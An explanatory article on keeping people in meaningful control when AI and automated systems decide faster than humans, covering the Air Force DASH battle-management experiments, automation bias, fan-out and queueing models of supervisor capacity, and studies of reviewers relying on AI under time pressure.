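# Human-machine teaming when the machine is faster: keeping people from becoming a bottleneck or a rubber stamp

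## What goes wrong when a machine decides faster than the person beside it?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more automated systems that share a task and depend on each other's output. A pilot and an autopilot form such a team, and so do a doctor and a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Engineers and psychologists studied such teams long before today's artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in cockpits and control rooms, where the machine handled routine work while a person set the goals, watched, and stepped in when something went wrong. Researchers call this division of labour supervisory control. AI has extended it to work that used to be left to human judgement, such as planning, diagnosis and writing software. The machine now often produces an option in seconds that the person responsible for it needs minutes or hours to judge. Much of the field therefore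 studies how people can keep real control without losing the machine's speed.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that calling people and software a "team" raises false expectations of the software, and he prefers the term "supertools". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US experts, uses the word "team" because the members depend on each other, but the committee denies that the word implies equal authority.

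### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that timed people and planning software on the same kinds of problem. During two-week events at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, software teams, most of them from private companies, wrote tools for air battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks during a fight.

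DASH 1, in April, dealt with the early step of working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something that has appeared on the battlefield. Battle managers played one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the prototypes. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the teams' average decision time fell seven-fold, and the software made errors at about the human rate.

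DASH 2 followed in July and tested choosing a weapon for a target. Staff using their usual methods made three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools made ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters those figures and added that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were small. Claude's example was a plan that would look sensible to anyone who hadn't checked the forecast, but it chose a weapon with an infrared sensor and took no account of cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

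The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) was more positive. It rated the software about as accurate as people, though it also mentioned a tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time and would have exceeded 90% with a single fix. Both accounts can be true, since people make bad plans too. Claude attributed the flaws to the two-week schedule.

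In DASH 3, held in September, the tools had to produce whole courses of action, such as for an airstrike or for protecting a disabled ship. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were judged viable and tactically valid. Machines took less than a minute, and the best reached 97%, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

That comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind DASH, listed the reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The participants had not trained for these problems, the organisers deliberately stressed them, and they had to work from about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing, with unclassified substitutes for the data they knew. The company behind the 97% had reworked the whole briefing so that its tool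 could process it. Much of the simulation lacked weather, the factor in Claude's example, and staff entered it by hand as closed airfields or delays. Drawing up courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Still, people in a real war would also be stressed and short of familiar information, so the result is hard to dismiss.

The Air Force measured the speed, number and quality of the plans. Its published accounts don't include how long battle managers needed to judge a machine's plan or how many bad plans they caught. The seven-fold drop in DASH 1 comes closest, because it covers the person's share of the decision as well as the machine's. But hasty approval could produce a drop of that size as easily as quick, sound judgement could. A research unit collected workload data during DASH 2, but the official release includes no numbers from it. The 97% in DASH 3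 measures the quality of the plans, not how well people could pick out the other 3%.

Follow-up work in 2026 has not filled this gap. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), published while analysis was still under way, reports that the Air Force chained three tools together in May. One captain said that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking could now do five or six in that time. That is roughly ten minutes per tasking, but nobody has said how much of it was spent on checking. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the scientist leading a further sprint said that a well-designed team frees the operator's mental resources, but gave no figures. Corbett's *AGAMOTTO* (2026) describes an Army prototype that simulates and proposes plans for small units. A planned study will examine the mental and time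 burden on their leaders.

### Bottleneck and rubber stamp

The person can become a bottleneck, so that the whole process runs only as fast as they do. Or they can become a rubber stamp, approving the machine's proposals without examining them closely enough to catch a wrong one.

In DASH 2, the tools faced about 20 problems in an hour, or one every three minutes. Suppose a proper check of one weapon choice takes six minutes (an invented figure, since no real one is public), because the battle manager has to compare the target, the weapon's sensor, the forecast and the risk to civilians. One person would then be a bottleneck, clearing ten problems in the hour and leaving ten waiting. Software twice as fast would save only about 1% of the total time, because each decision takes eight seconds of computing and 360 seconds of checking.

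Speeding up the person clears the queue but weakens the check. Our battle manager can get through all 20 problems by spending three minutes on each, but has to skip half the check, most likely whatever takes effort to look up, such as the cloud over the target. At thirty seconds a plan, the battle manager can do little more than glance at whether the plan looks normal, and a subtly wrong plan does look normal. The arrangement appears to have improved, because the queue is gone and a person has approved every plan. Ordering the battle manager to check more carefully brings the queue back.

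For a given person and kind of decision, changing the pace of work to stop the person from being a bottleneck tends to make them a rubber stamp, and vice versa. The pressure toward rubber-stamping is stronger, because everyone can see a queue, while a missed error stays hidden until it does harm. People also have less and less reason to check a machine that is usually right, which is one reason they approve its output reflexively. Avoiding both failures means changing something other than the person's pace: which decisions reach a person, how many people share them, when they are judged, or how much work a sound check takes.

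According to the National Academies, a NATO working group concluded that a person controlling a system needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to engage with it, a sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A person reduced to a rubber stamp, with an approve button and four seconds to decide, has the first two but probably little of the rest.

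### In, on and out of the loop

Designers describe a person's role in an automated decision by where the person stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until that person approves, as when a banking app fills in a payment and waits for the customer's fingerprint. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, as with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. A person is out of the loop when the machine acts before anyone can approve or stop it, as an airbag does.

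People use these labels loosely. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a human on the loop as someone who makes some final decisions after the computer has done all the recommending, triaging and sequencing. By the definitions above, that person is still in the loop, because nothing happens without approval. But Ohlund's usage reflects a real difference in how much the computer does before the approval. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for those 20 or so problems in one hour, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). A person reviewing all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their output, so the person chose from the top of a list and trusted the tool's ranking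 of some 300 options per problem.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a finer scale, with ten levels of automation, in their work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. Over levels 2 to 4 the computer lists the options, narrows them down and then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it announces an action and gives the person a fixed time to stop it, now often called a veto window. A phone that will install an update tonight unless its owner cancels is at level 6. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts first and is less and less obliged to inform the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person.

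Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that one number rarely describes a whole system, because a machine can take over different parts of a task to different degrees. They distinguished between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A car's navigation system collects traffic reports, estimates journey times and picks a route, but leaves the steering to the driver. The DASH tools divided the work in much the same way.

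Some critics consider such scales unscientific and think they treat people and machines too readily as interchangeable parts. According to the National Academies' summary, defenders reply that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and can change as the work goes on. The scale also leaves out time, apart from the veto window, which limits its use for teams whose members work at different speeds. At level 5, the person has the same formal power whether approval takes an hour or a second.

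### What watching does to the watcher

The value of that power depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. In the infrared case, the battle manager would have to notice the cloud, understand that it blocks the sensor, and foresee that the weapon will miss. People gain much of this awareness by making a plan themselves, so those who receive a finished plan have to build it afterwards.

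Decades of research show that people often fail to monitor automated systems well. The National Academies attribute this to lapses of vigilance, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine, and the lower engagement of people who only monitor. Specialists call this being "out of the loop," even when the person formally has a role in the decision. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing.

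People are also poor judges of their own awareness. A meta-analysis of 37 studies that Endsley cites found very little correlation between how aware people felt and how aware they were. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported they had become more complacent. Asking reviewers whether they had enough time may therefore reveal very little about whether they did.

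Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without weighing other evidence. It leads to over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice from the machine. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. According to Endsley, the bias can work by anchoring people on the machine's recommendation, so that they look for information with that answer already in mind and tend to confirm it.

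If a tool errs in one plan out of ten and a reviewer catches eight errors out of ten, two bad plans in a hundred get through. This calculation holds only if eight out of ten is the rate at which the reviewer catches errors after seeing the machine's answer. The same person may do a good deal better on plans from another source, or on problems worked from scratch, and an organisation that uses that record will overestimate how many of the machine's errors its reviewer catches.

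### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic account of why this keeps happening. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. People are poorly placed to do either. They are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, and the skills they need to take over fade because the machine now does the work. They also have to take over when the situation is abnormal and the workload is at its peak. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

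Endsley extends the argument to AI with five ironies. One of them, that AI is still not very intelligent, described the systems of early 2023 and is now badly out of date; in DASH 3 the best tool's plans were sound twice as often as people's. The other four hold up better because they concern the people. The more a system learns and adapts, the harder it is for users to keep an accurate picture of how it works. The more capable it is, the less people compensate for its weaknesses, for example by watching it more closely when it is likely to fail. Its opacity hides its limits and biases from the users who should correct for them. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to tell whether it deserves trust.

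The underlying problem is what Endsley calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they must. If that is right, better machines will make errors rarer, which is a large benefit, but oversight will still be a problem because people will be less ready for the errors that remain.

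### Three kinds of speed gap

The DASH reports use "faster than a person" for three different quantities without distinguishing them. Claude's figures imply that the machine delivered its batch of plans 120 times sooner. Breaking Defense divided the time by the number of plans and calculated that the machine was 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund, speaking of the same experiment, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster.

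Time per decision is the delay between a problem and an answer, and it matters most when irreversible harm could occur before the answer arrives. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in US fighter aircraft takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the National Academies note that it has saved several lives. Asking the pilot for approval first would defeat its purpose. The same gap between a machine that takes seconds and a person who takes minutes may be harmless when nothing irreversible will happen in the next hour.

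A team can fall behind on the volume of decisions per hour even when no single decision is urgent. Adding staff or sending people fewer cases can help. People fall further behind when each has several machines to supervise, because human attention limits how many anyone can handle. In a December 2026 discussion of uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed ones, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, spoke of "a massive cognitive load that is literally overwhelming" operators in real time (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*).

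A person also needs time to understand a decision well enough to judge it. Ten reviewers can examine ten plans at once, but each still needs that time, and someone trained only in air operations may need longer to judge a plan that draws on space, naval and cyber forces. Even a slow machine can leave too little time for review. Corbett's Army prototype may take up to six hours to return a result, for units that sometimes have only a few hours to plan. When time is that short, a tool that takes the full six hours leaves the leader no time to study its plan before giving the order.

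## How many fast machines can one person supervise?

A person who has to check every plan limits what a faster machine can gain. Suppose making a plan takes m minutes and checking it takes h minutes. If a machine makes the plan k times faster and the check takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

(h + m) / (h + m/k)

If m = 19, as in DASH 3, and k = 19, the machine needs one minute. Assuming the check takes five minutes, the whole job falls from 24 minutes to six, which is four times faster. Even an instantaneous machine would make it only 4.8 times faster (24/5). Cutting the check from five minutes to three would help more, because the job would then take four minutes, making it six times faster than the original.

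Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI agents, where extra agents cannot speed up the human thinking that the unfamiliar parts of a task require.

The formula may overestimate the gain, because a person can take longer to check a plan when a machine made it. If the check takes ten minutes instead of five, the gain falls from 4 to about 2.2.

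The machine can start on the next plan while the person checks the last one. Output then rises until the person is checking without a break, at 12 plans an hour, compared with 2.5 when one person did everything. Beyond that point, a faster machine only adds to the plans waiting to be checked. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) says real review requires V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. An organisation can break this condition without a queue forming if reviewers check each output less thoroughly. For example, patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted, and the same paper cites evidence that they then search less and grant more patents, of lower average validity.

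### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have studied a related problem since the early 2000s: how many machines one person can keep working. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Interaction time (IT) is the time a person spends on a robot each time it needs attention. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can then run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. One cycle lasts NT + IT, and the robot occupies the person for IT of it. Fan-out (FO), the number of robots one person can supervise effectively, is the whole cycle divided by the part that needs the person:

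FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

A robot that needs two minutes of attention and then runs for ten takes up a sixth of the person's time, so one person can supervise six of them.

Olsen and Wood (2004) derived the formula in *Fan-out* by dividing a robot's active time by its interaction time. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so it is active for NT + IT, which gives the result above. A factory robot that stands still while someone sets it up is active only for NT, so the "+ 1" drops out and the example gives five robots.

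Olsen and Wood tested the idea on simulated robots searching a maze for targets. They ran the trials as races with prizes because some of their earlier, paid volunteers had made little effort. Each participant had 18 robots. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the average for the path-planning robots rose to 9.1. The estimated effort per interaction was about the same throughout, so the gains came from robots running longer on their own.

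By contrast, when Olsen and Wood made one type of robot five times as fast, the number that people kept moving fell from 4.4 to 1.6. A faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner, so it needs help again sooner. People still got more out of the faster robots in total, but multiplying speed by the number of moving robots suggests that total movement less than doubled. The need for human help offset most of the extra speed, much as it does in the planning example.

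People spend most of the interaction time thinking. They have to pick the robot that most needs help, work out what it was doing, decide what it should do next, and enter the command. Better controls mainly shorten the last step, which usually takes a small part of the time. Olsen and Goodrich thought regaining the context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were, and expected it to take more effort as the number of robots grew. They also warned that greater autonomy can backfire. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing those instructions could take longer than the autonomy saves.

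### The cost of waiting

The basic formula describes an ideal supervisor who turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time (WT), the time a machine spends below an acceptable level of performance before the person starts to deal with it:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Wait time builds up when a machine needs help but the person is busy with another one or has not noticed. It does not include the time the person spends working out a solution and entering it, which is already counted in IT. In the earlier example, with NT = 10 and IT = 2, an average wait of three minutes cuts the number of machines one person can supervise from six to three.

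To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft on a mission to destroy a series of targets, each within a set period. Nine of the 12 were officers or officer cadets, and none had operated real unmanned aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves, but their supervisor had to change routes and schedules when something unexpected happened. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

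The participants worked with one of four levels of decision support, three people to each:

- At the manual level, a table listed targets, times and the next expected action.
- At the passive level, a coloured timeline displayed the same information.
- At the active level, the timeline also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and the software recommended schedule changes to relieve them.
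- At the "superactive" level, the software armed and fired the weapons itself, after a 30-second veto window.

When Cummings and Mitchell included the measured waits in the formula, the predicted number of aircraft one person could handle in the busier session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of support. The smallest drop was at the superactive level, where the software had taken over arming and firing. Unnoticed need made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, even with interaction counted as waiting. Waits in queues averaged 35 seconds, compared with 264 seconds for unnoticed need.

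These percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level. The measure of unnoticed need is also imperfect. It relied on recorded activity, so a need counted as unnoticed when an aircraft had a problem and the record showed the person doing nothing about it or anything else. Someone thinking hard without touching the mouse could have been counted as missing the problem.

People at the active level did worst. Its recommendations were meant to spread out their work, but using them took more attention than it saved. When nothing urgent was happening, people fixated on clearing the busy periods the software had highlighted. Following a recommendation removed one conflict but sometimes created another, so there was often something left to fix. While they adjusted the schedule, they lost track of the aircraft, and difficult replanning problems piled up late in the session.

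### How well the formulas predict

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) compared the formulas with people's results. Twelve participants directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get out before the maze blew up. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. But people with six or eight robots left more robots behind in the maze. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

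None of the formulas predicted this consistently. The basic formula gave higher estimates when people had more robots in the test, because neglect time depended on the supervisor as well as the robot. People with two robots micromanaged them, while people with eight tended to leave each one alone until it reached its goal. Adding wait time made the estimates steadier but too low, possibly because the formula counts all the time a robot spends waiting as time that takes up the person's attention, when the person is often helping another robot.

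Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, also concluded that the basic fan-out formula is too cautious and gives a lower bound on the largest practical team. Real tasks vary in length, so a person with six robots will sometimes have nothing to do and could use that time to help a seventh. But adding a robot also means longer waits whenever several need help at once. In Mau's simulations, robots surveyed an area much faster when the person gave priority to tasks that let robots return to working alone sooner, instead of taking requests in order of arrival.

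Published estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* attributes much of the disagreement to experiments that mixed watching with intervening. In that study, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles without intervening. TransportXtra's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor* reports that the Coventry University researchers settled on five as a workable number. The number would presumably be lower if participants also had to step in and solve problems.

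### Why a busy supervisor needs spare time

A person who supervises exactly as many machines as the basic formula allows is always busy. For example, six machines that each need two minutes of attention in every 12 fill the whole 12 minutes. This works only if no two machines need attention at the same time. Real requests often arrive together, and a person with no free time never catches up after a cluster of them.

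Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory to work out how long tasks wait for human attention. In a simple case, requests arrive at random and the time each one takes varies a good deal, with a standard deviation equal to the average. The average time from a request to its answer is then

service time / (1 − utilisation)

Service time is how long the person works on one request, and utilisation is the share of working time in which the person is busy. With an average service time of two minutes, the formula gives these results:

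| Utilisation | Requests per hour | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 4 minutes |
| 70% | 21 | 6.7 minutes |
| 90% | 27 | 20 minutes |

Raising the load from 70% to 90% adds six requests an hour and triples the average time to an answer. At 95%, the average would be 40 minutes, only two of which the person spends on the request itself. Waits grow this quickly because the person clears backlogs in the gaps between requests, and hardly any gaps remain near full load.

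The formula overstates the problem for someone supervising only a few machines. It assumes that new requests keep coming no matter how many are already waiting, but a machine that has stopped for an answer usually sends no more requests until it gets one. The queue therefore can't grow without limit, though the fast machines sit idle while they wait for the person.

Waits grow further when some checks take much longer than others. Suppose nine checks in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 11 minutes, so the average is still two. At 90% utilisation, the average time to an answer rises from 20 minutes to about 31. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI can create this pattern, because most drafts need only a short review while a few contain errors that get past review and take a long time to fix later. The wait can therefore grow even when the average time per task falls.

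Repairs also determine whether AI relieves an overloaded team. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes by hand, or eight minutes to review if AI drafts it, and an error that escapes review takes an hour to repair. If one draft in ten needs repair after review, using AI takes 14 minutes of human time per task on average, which helps. If one in four does, it takes 23 minutes and makes the overload worse, however quickly the AI produces drafts.

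In the same model, every minute spent on one draft delays all the others in the queue, so careful review causes more total delay as the queue grows. Reviewers who weigh that delay rationally let more drafts through unchecked and spend less time on those they do check. A bottleneck can therefore turn even a conscientious reviewer into a rubber stamp. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this result mathematically, not by observing reviewers, but the patent examiners behaved in much the same way.

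Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The figure is better read as a rule of thumb than as a constant of human psychology, because the queueing formula has no sudden change at 70% and one of the studies was itself a queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload. Air traffic planners still use it. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, sets the theoretical capacity of a sector of airspace at the point where a controller's identifiable tasks fill 42 minutes of each hour. The other 18 minutes are for recovery and for work that is hard to log, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. In the example of six machines, a 70% limit would allow one person to supervise four.

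So supervisors need spare capacity partly to notice which machines need help. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, 2010) add that a person with time to spare can return to a machine before its performance falls to the minimum. In their simulation, total performance peaked when the person had half their capacity free, although they say the exact figure depends on the model's settings. Two people with five robots each also outperformed one person with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication.

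Their experiment with 48 people gives the idea weaker support. Participants searched a simulated site for explosives, either alone or in pairs. Each member of a pair controlled over a third fewer robots than someone working alone. In the harder version of the task, pair members also answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental effort. But a pair found only about 9% more mines than one person. Whetten and colleagues think the easy mines ran out, which left the second person little to add. Sharing the robots freed up attention, but the experiment doesn't show that the team used it to do better work.

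### From robots to AI agents

Much of this also applies to people who supervise AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so supervisors have to decide where to direct their limited attention. Queues form here too, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) finds that each answer a shared supervisor gives delays the other waiting tasks.

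Programmers who run several coding agents at once report numbers and problems similar to those in the robotics research. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers experienced at this. Eight usually ran three agents, and most ran between two and four. They often failed to notice that an agent had stopped to ask a question, another case of unnoticed need, and one described the delay as "wasting my agent's time". Long and colleagues then built a tool that helped developers divide up the work, logged what each agent had done and showed which ones needed attention. In a test with 16 developers, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute.

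The fan-out formula fits agents less well than it fits robots, because it assumes similar machines doing independent jobs. One coding agent may be repairing a database while another redesigns a web page, so the person has more to recall at each switch. Agents that edit the same files can also interfere with each other's work, and one developer found that sorting out the overlaps took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Much of the interaction also now comes before the agent starts, when the developer writes down the goal, the constraints and what counts as success.

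Neglect time is also harder to determine. A robot stuck against a wall has visibly stopped making progress, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep producing plausible work for an hour. The time until it asks for help can therefore be much longer than the time it can safely run alone.

The biggest difference is that someone must understand what the agent produces as well as keep it going. Long and colleagues left code review out of their test, and the developers reported no significant improvement in their control over the agents or in their success at redirecting them. The rise to 3.25 agents is therefore evidence about keeping agents busy, but it is little evidence of how many agents' work a person can check.

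Suppose an agent works alone for an hour and then needs two minutes of steering. The basic formula gives a fan-out of 31. If the hour's work also takes 28 minutes to review, interaction time rises to 30 minutes and fan-out drops to three, or to two if the agent is idle during the review. Letting the agent run for two hours barely changes the result, because there is twice as much work to review. Longer runs let one person supervise many more agents only if review time grows more slowly than the work the agents produce.

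## What does time pressure do to people who decide with machine advice?

A reviewer who falls behind a fast machine can catch up by spending less time on each item. How much accuracy is lost depends on how quickly a check turns up useful evidence. Psychologists often study this with evidence-accumulation models, in which a person gathers evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough. According to *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026), time limits may lower the amount of evidence people require, so they decide sooner but may make more mistakes.

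### Trading accuracy for speed

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether a plan is sound. Each look at the plan adds a little evidence, some of it misleading. On average, the evidence moves towards the right answer at a rate v, which is higher when the reviewer is skilled or the fault is obvious. The reviewer decides when the balance of evidence for either answer reaches a threshold, a. With the noise in the evidence set to 1, the simplest version of the model gives

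accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Here exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and tanh(x) climbs from 0 towards 1 as x grows.

If v = 1 and a = 1, the reviewer is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving the threshold cuts the time to 0.23 and the accuracy to 73%. The reviewer gets through more than three times as many plans, but the error rate more than doubles, from 12% to 27%. Doubling the threshold to 2 raises accuracy to 98% but takes 2.5 times as long as a threshold of 1. Even a quick look is much more accurate than guessing, but each further gain in accuracy takes more time than the last.

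Subtle faults are harder to catch at any speed. If the evidence comes in half as fast (v = 0.5), accuracy is 73% at the higher threshold and 62% at the lower one. The model suits quick choices between two answers better than long reviews, because someone who studies a plan for several minutes also has to decide what to look up.

A machine's advice can enter the model as a head start for the answer it recommends. The balance of evidence then begins at z instead of zero, where z is positive if the advice is right and negative if it is wrong:

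accuracy = (1 − exp(−2v(a + z))) / (1 − exp(−4av))

A head start of 0.25 is modest. A rational person would give that much to advice they expected to be right 62% of the time. With v = 1, accuracy becomes:

| | Unhurried (a = 1) | Hurried (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 88% | 73% |
| Right advice | 94% | 90% |
| Wrong advice | 79% | 46% |

Wrong advice lowers an unhurried reviewer's accuracy by about a tenth and a hurried reviewer's by more than a third. The advice initially biases both toward the machine's answer by the same amount, but the hurried reviewer gathers less evidence to counter that bias.

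Average accuracy can hide this effect. If the tool is right nine times in ten, time pressure lowers overall accuracy from 92% to 85%, a smaller drop than the 15 percentage points for a reviewer who has no tool. But the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer misses rises from 21% to 54%.

Hurry can also make a check seem unnecessary. In this example, a threshold of 1 means the person wants to be 88% sure, and a threshold of 0.5 means 73%. Someone who believes a tool is right 80% of the time still has to look at the plan to become 88% sure. If 73% is enough, they can approve the tool's recommendation without looking at the plan.

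Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, use a related formula in which three things determine the odds a person gives to an answer:

odds = (evidence)^α × (advice)^β × (prior belief)^γ

Each term in brackets is a ratio of how strongly one source favours one answer over the other. Its exponent is the weight the person gives that source, and a perfectly rational person would set all three exponents to 1. A β above 1 means the person anchors on the machine's answer. The formula has no term for time, but a person with less time has weaker evidence of their own, so the advice counts for more even when β = 1. People who rely more on a machine under time pressure may be acting sensibly, so a study has to look at what they do when the machine is wrong.

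### Professionals under time limits

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable when the share is too low. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. The participants first worked alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

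Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). A pathologist who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and then said 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference was statistically significant but small, and would move the final estimate in the example by about one percentage point.

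The average errors resemble the pattern in the model. When the professionals worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, it rose only from 11.7 to 12.2. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. They called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. These reversals occurred in 19 of 280 judgements without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it. The average error in these cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points with the countdown, but with only 19 cases in each condition, a few bad estimates could account for much of the rise.

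The professionals' confidence hardly changed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier analysis of what appear to be the same judgements, reports confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

The reliance score counts any change between the two sittings as reliance, but people who estimate the same image twice, weeks apart, will often give different answers without any advice. A countdown is also an artificial kind of pressure, since pathologists in a hospital usually hurry because more cases are waiting. Experience seemed to reduce reliance somewhat. Each step up, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, went with a drop of 0.06, as large as the rise under the countdown.

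Programmers also relied more on AI under time pressure when their limits were set in hours. In *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 40 experienced freelance developers built small web applications with any AI tools they liked, half with a one-hour limit and half with a four-hour limit. Software recorded what each developer did, and a language model estimated how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of steps that AI saved, so a developer who took 150 steps instead of an estimated 200 would score 0.25.

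The score averaged 0.451 with a one-hour limit and 0.308 with four hours. Developers with one hour also gave the AI's output less scrutiny. They used it with little or no change in 26% of interactions, compared with 12% in the four-hour group, and rejected it in 16%, compared with 23%.

Padmakumar and colleagues ran the experiment to test the score. They assumed that time pressure increases reliance and took the difference between the groups as a sign that the score works, so the result is weaker evidence that time pressure has this effect. A larger share of the code also came from AI in the one-hour group (15% compared with 5%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

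Heavier reliance isn't always a mistake either. A developer with one hour may be right to delegate more than a developer with four. Padmakumar and colleagues quizzed developers on how their own programs worked, and those who relied more on AI did only slightly worse (a correlation of −0.15). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded the roughly 30% who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code. Some of that group had used AI to build features they didn't know how to write themselves.

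### Time before the advice and time after it

Experiments on time limits have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and another in which they depended less. This may be partly because "time pressure" covers different situations. Time before the advice lets people form their own view, while time after it lets them reconsider whichever answer they already have in mind.

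In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 paid online participants predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts such as past failures and hours of study. After 15 practice questions, they answered 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start of each question. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each and could not move on early. The researchers said that the AI was 85% accurate, but they had reversed its answer on eight questions that it would otherwise have got right.

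On those eight questions, people rejected the wrong answer 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. On the other questions, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. So the extra time helped people spot errors rather than making them disagree more in general. The estimate of the gain from the extra 15 seconds is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

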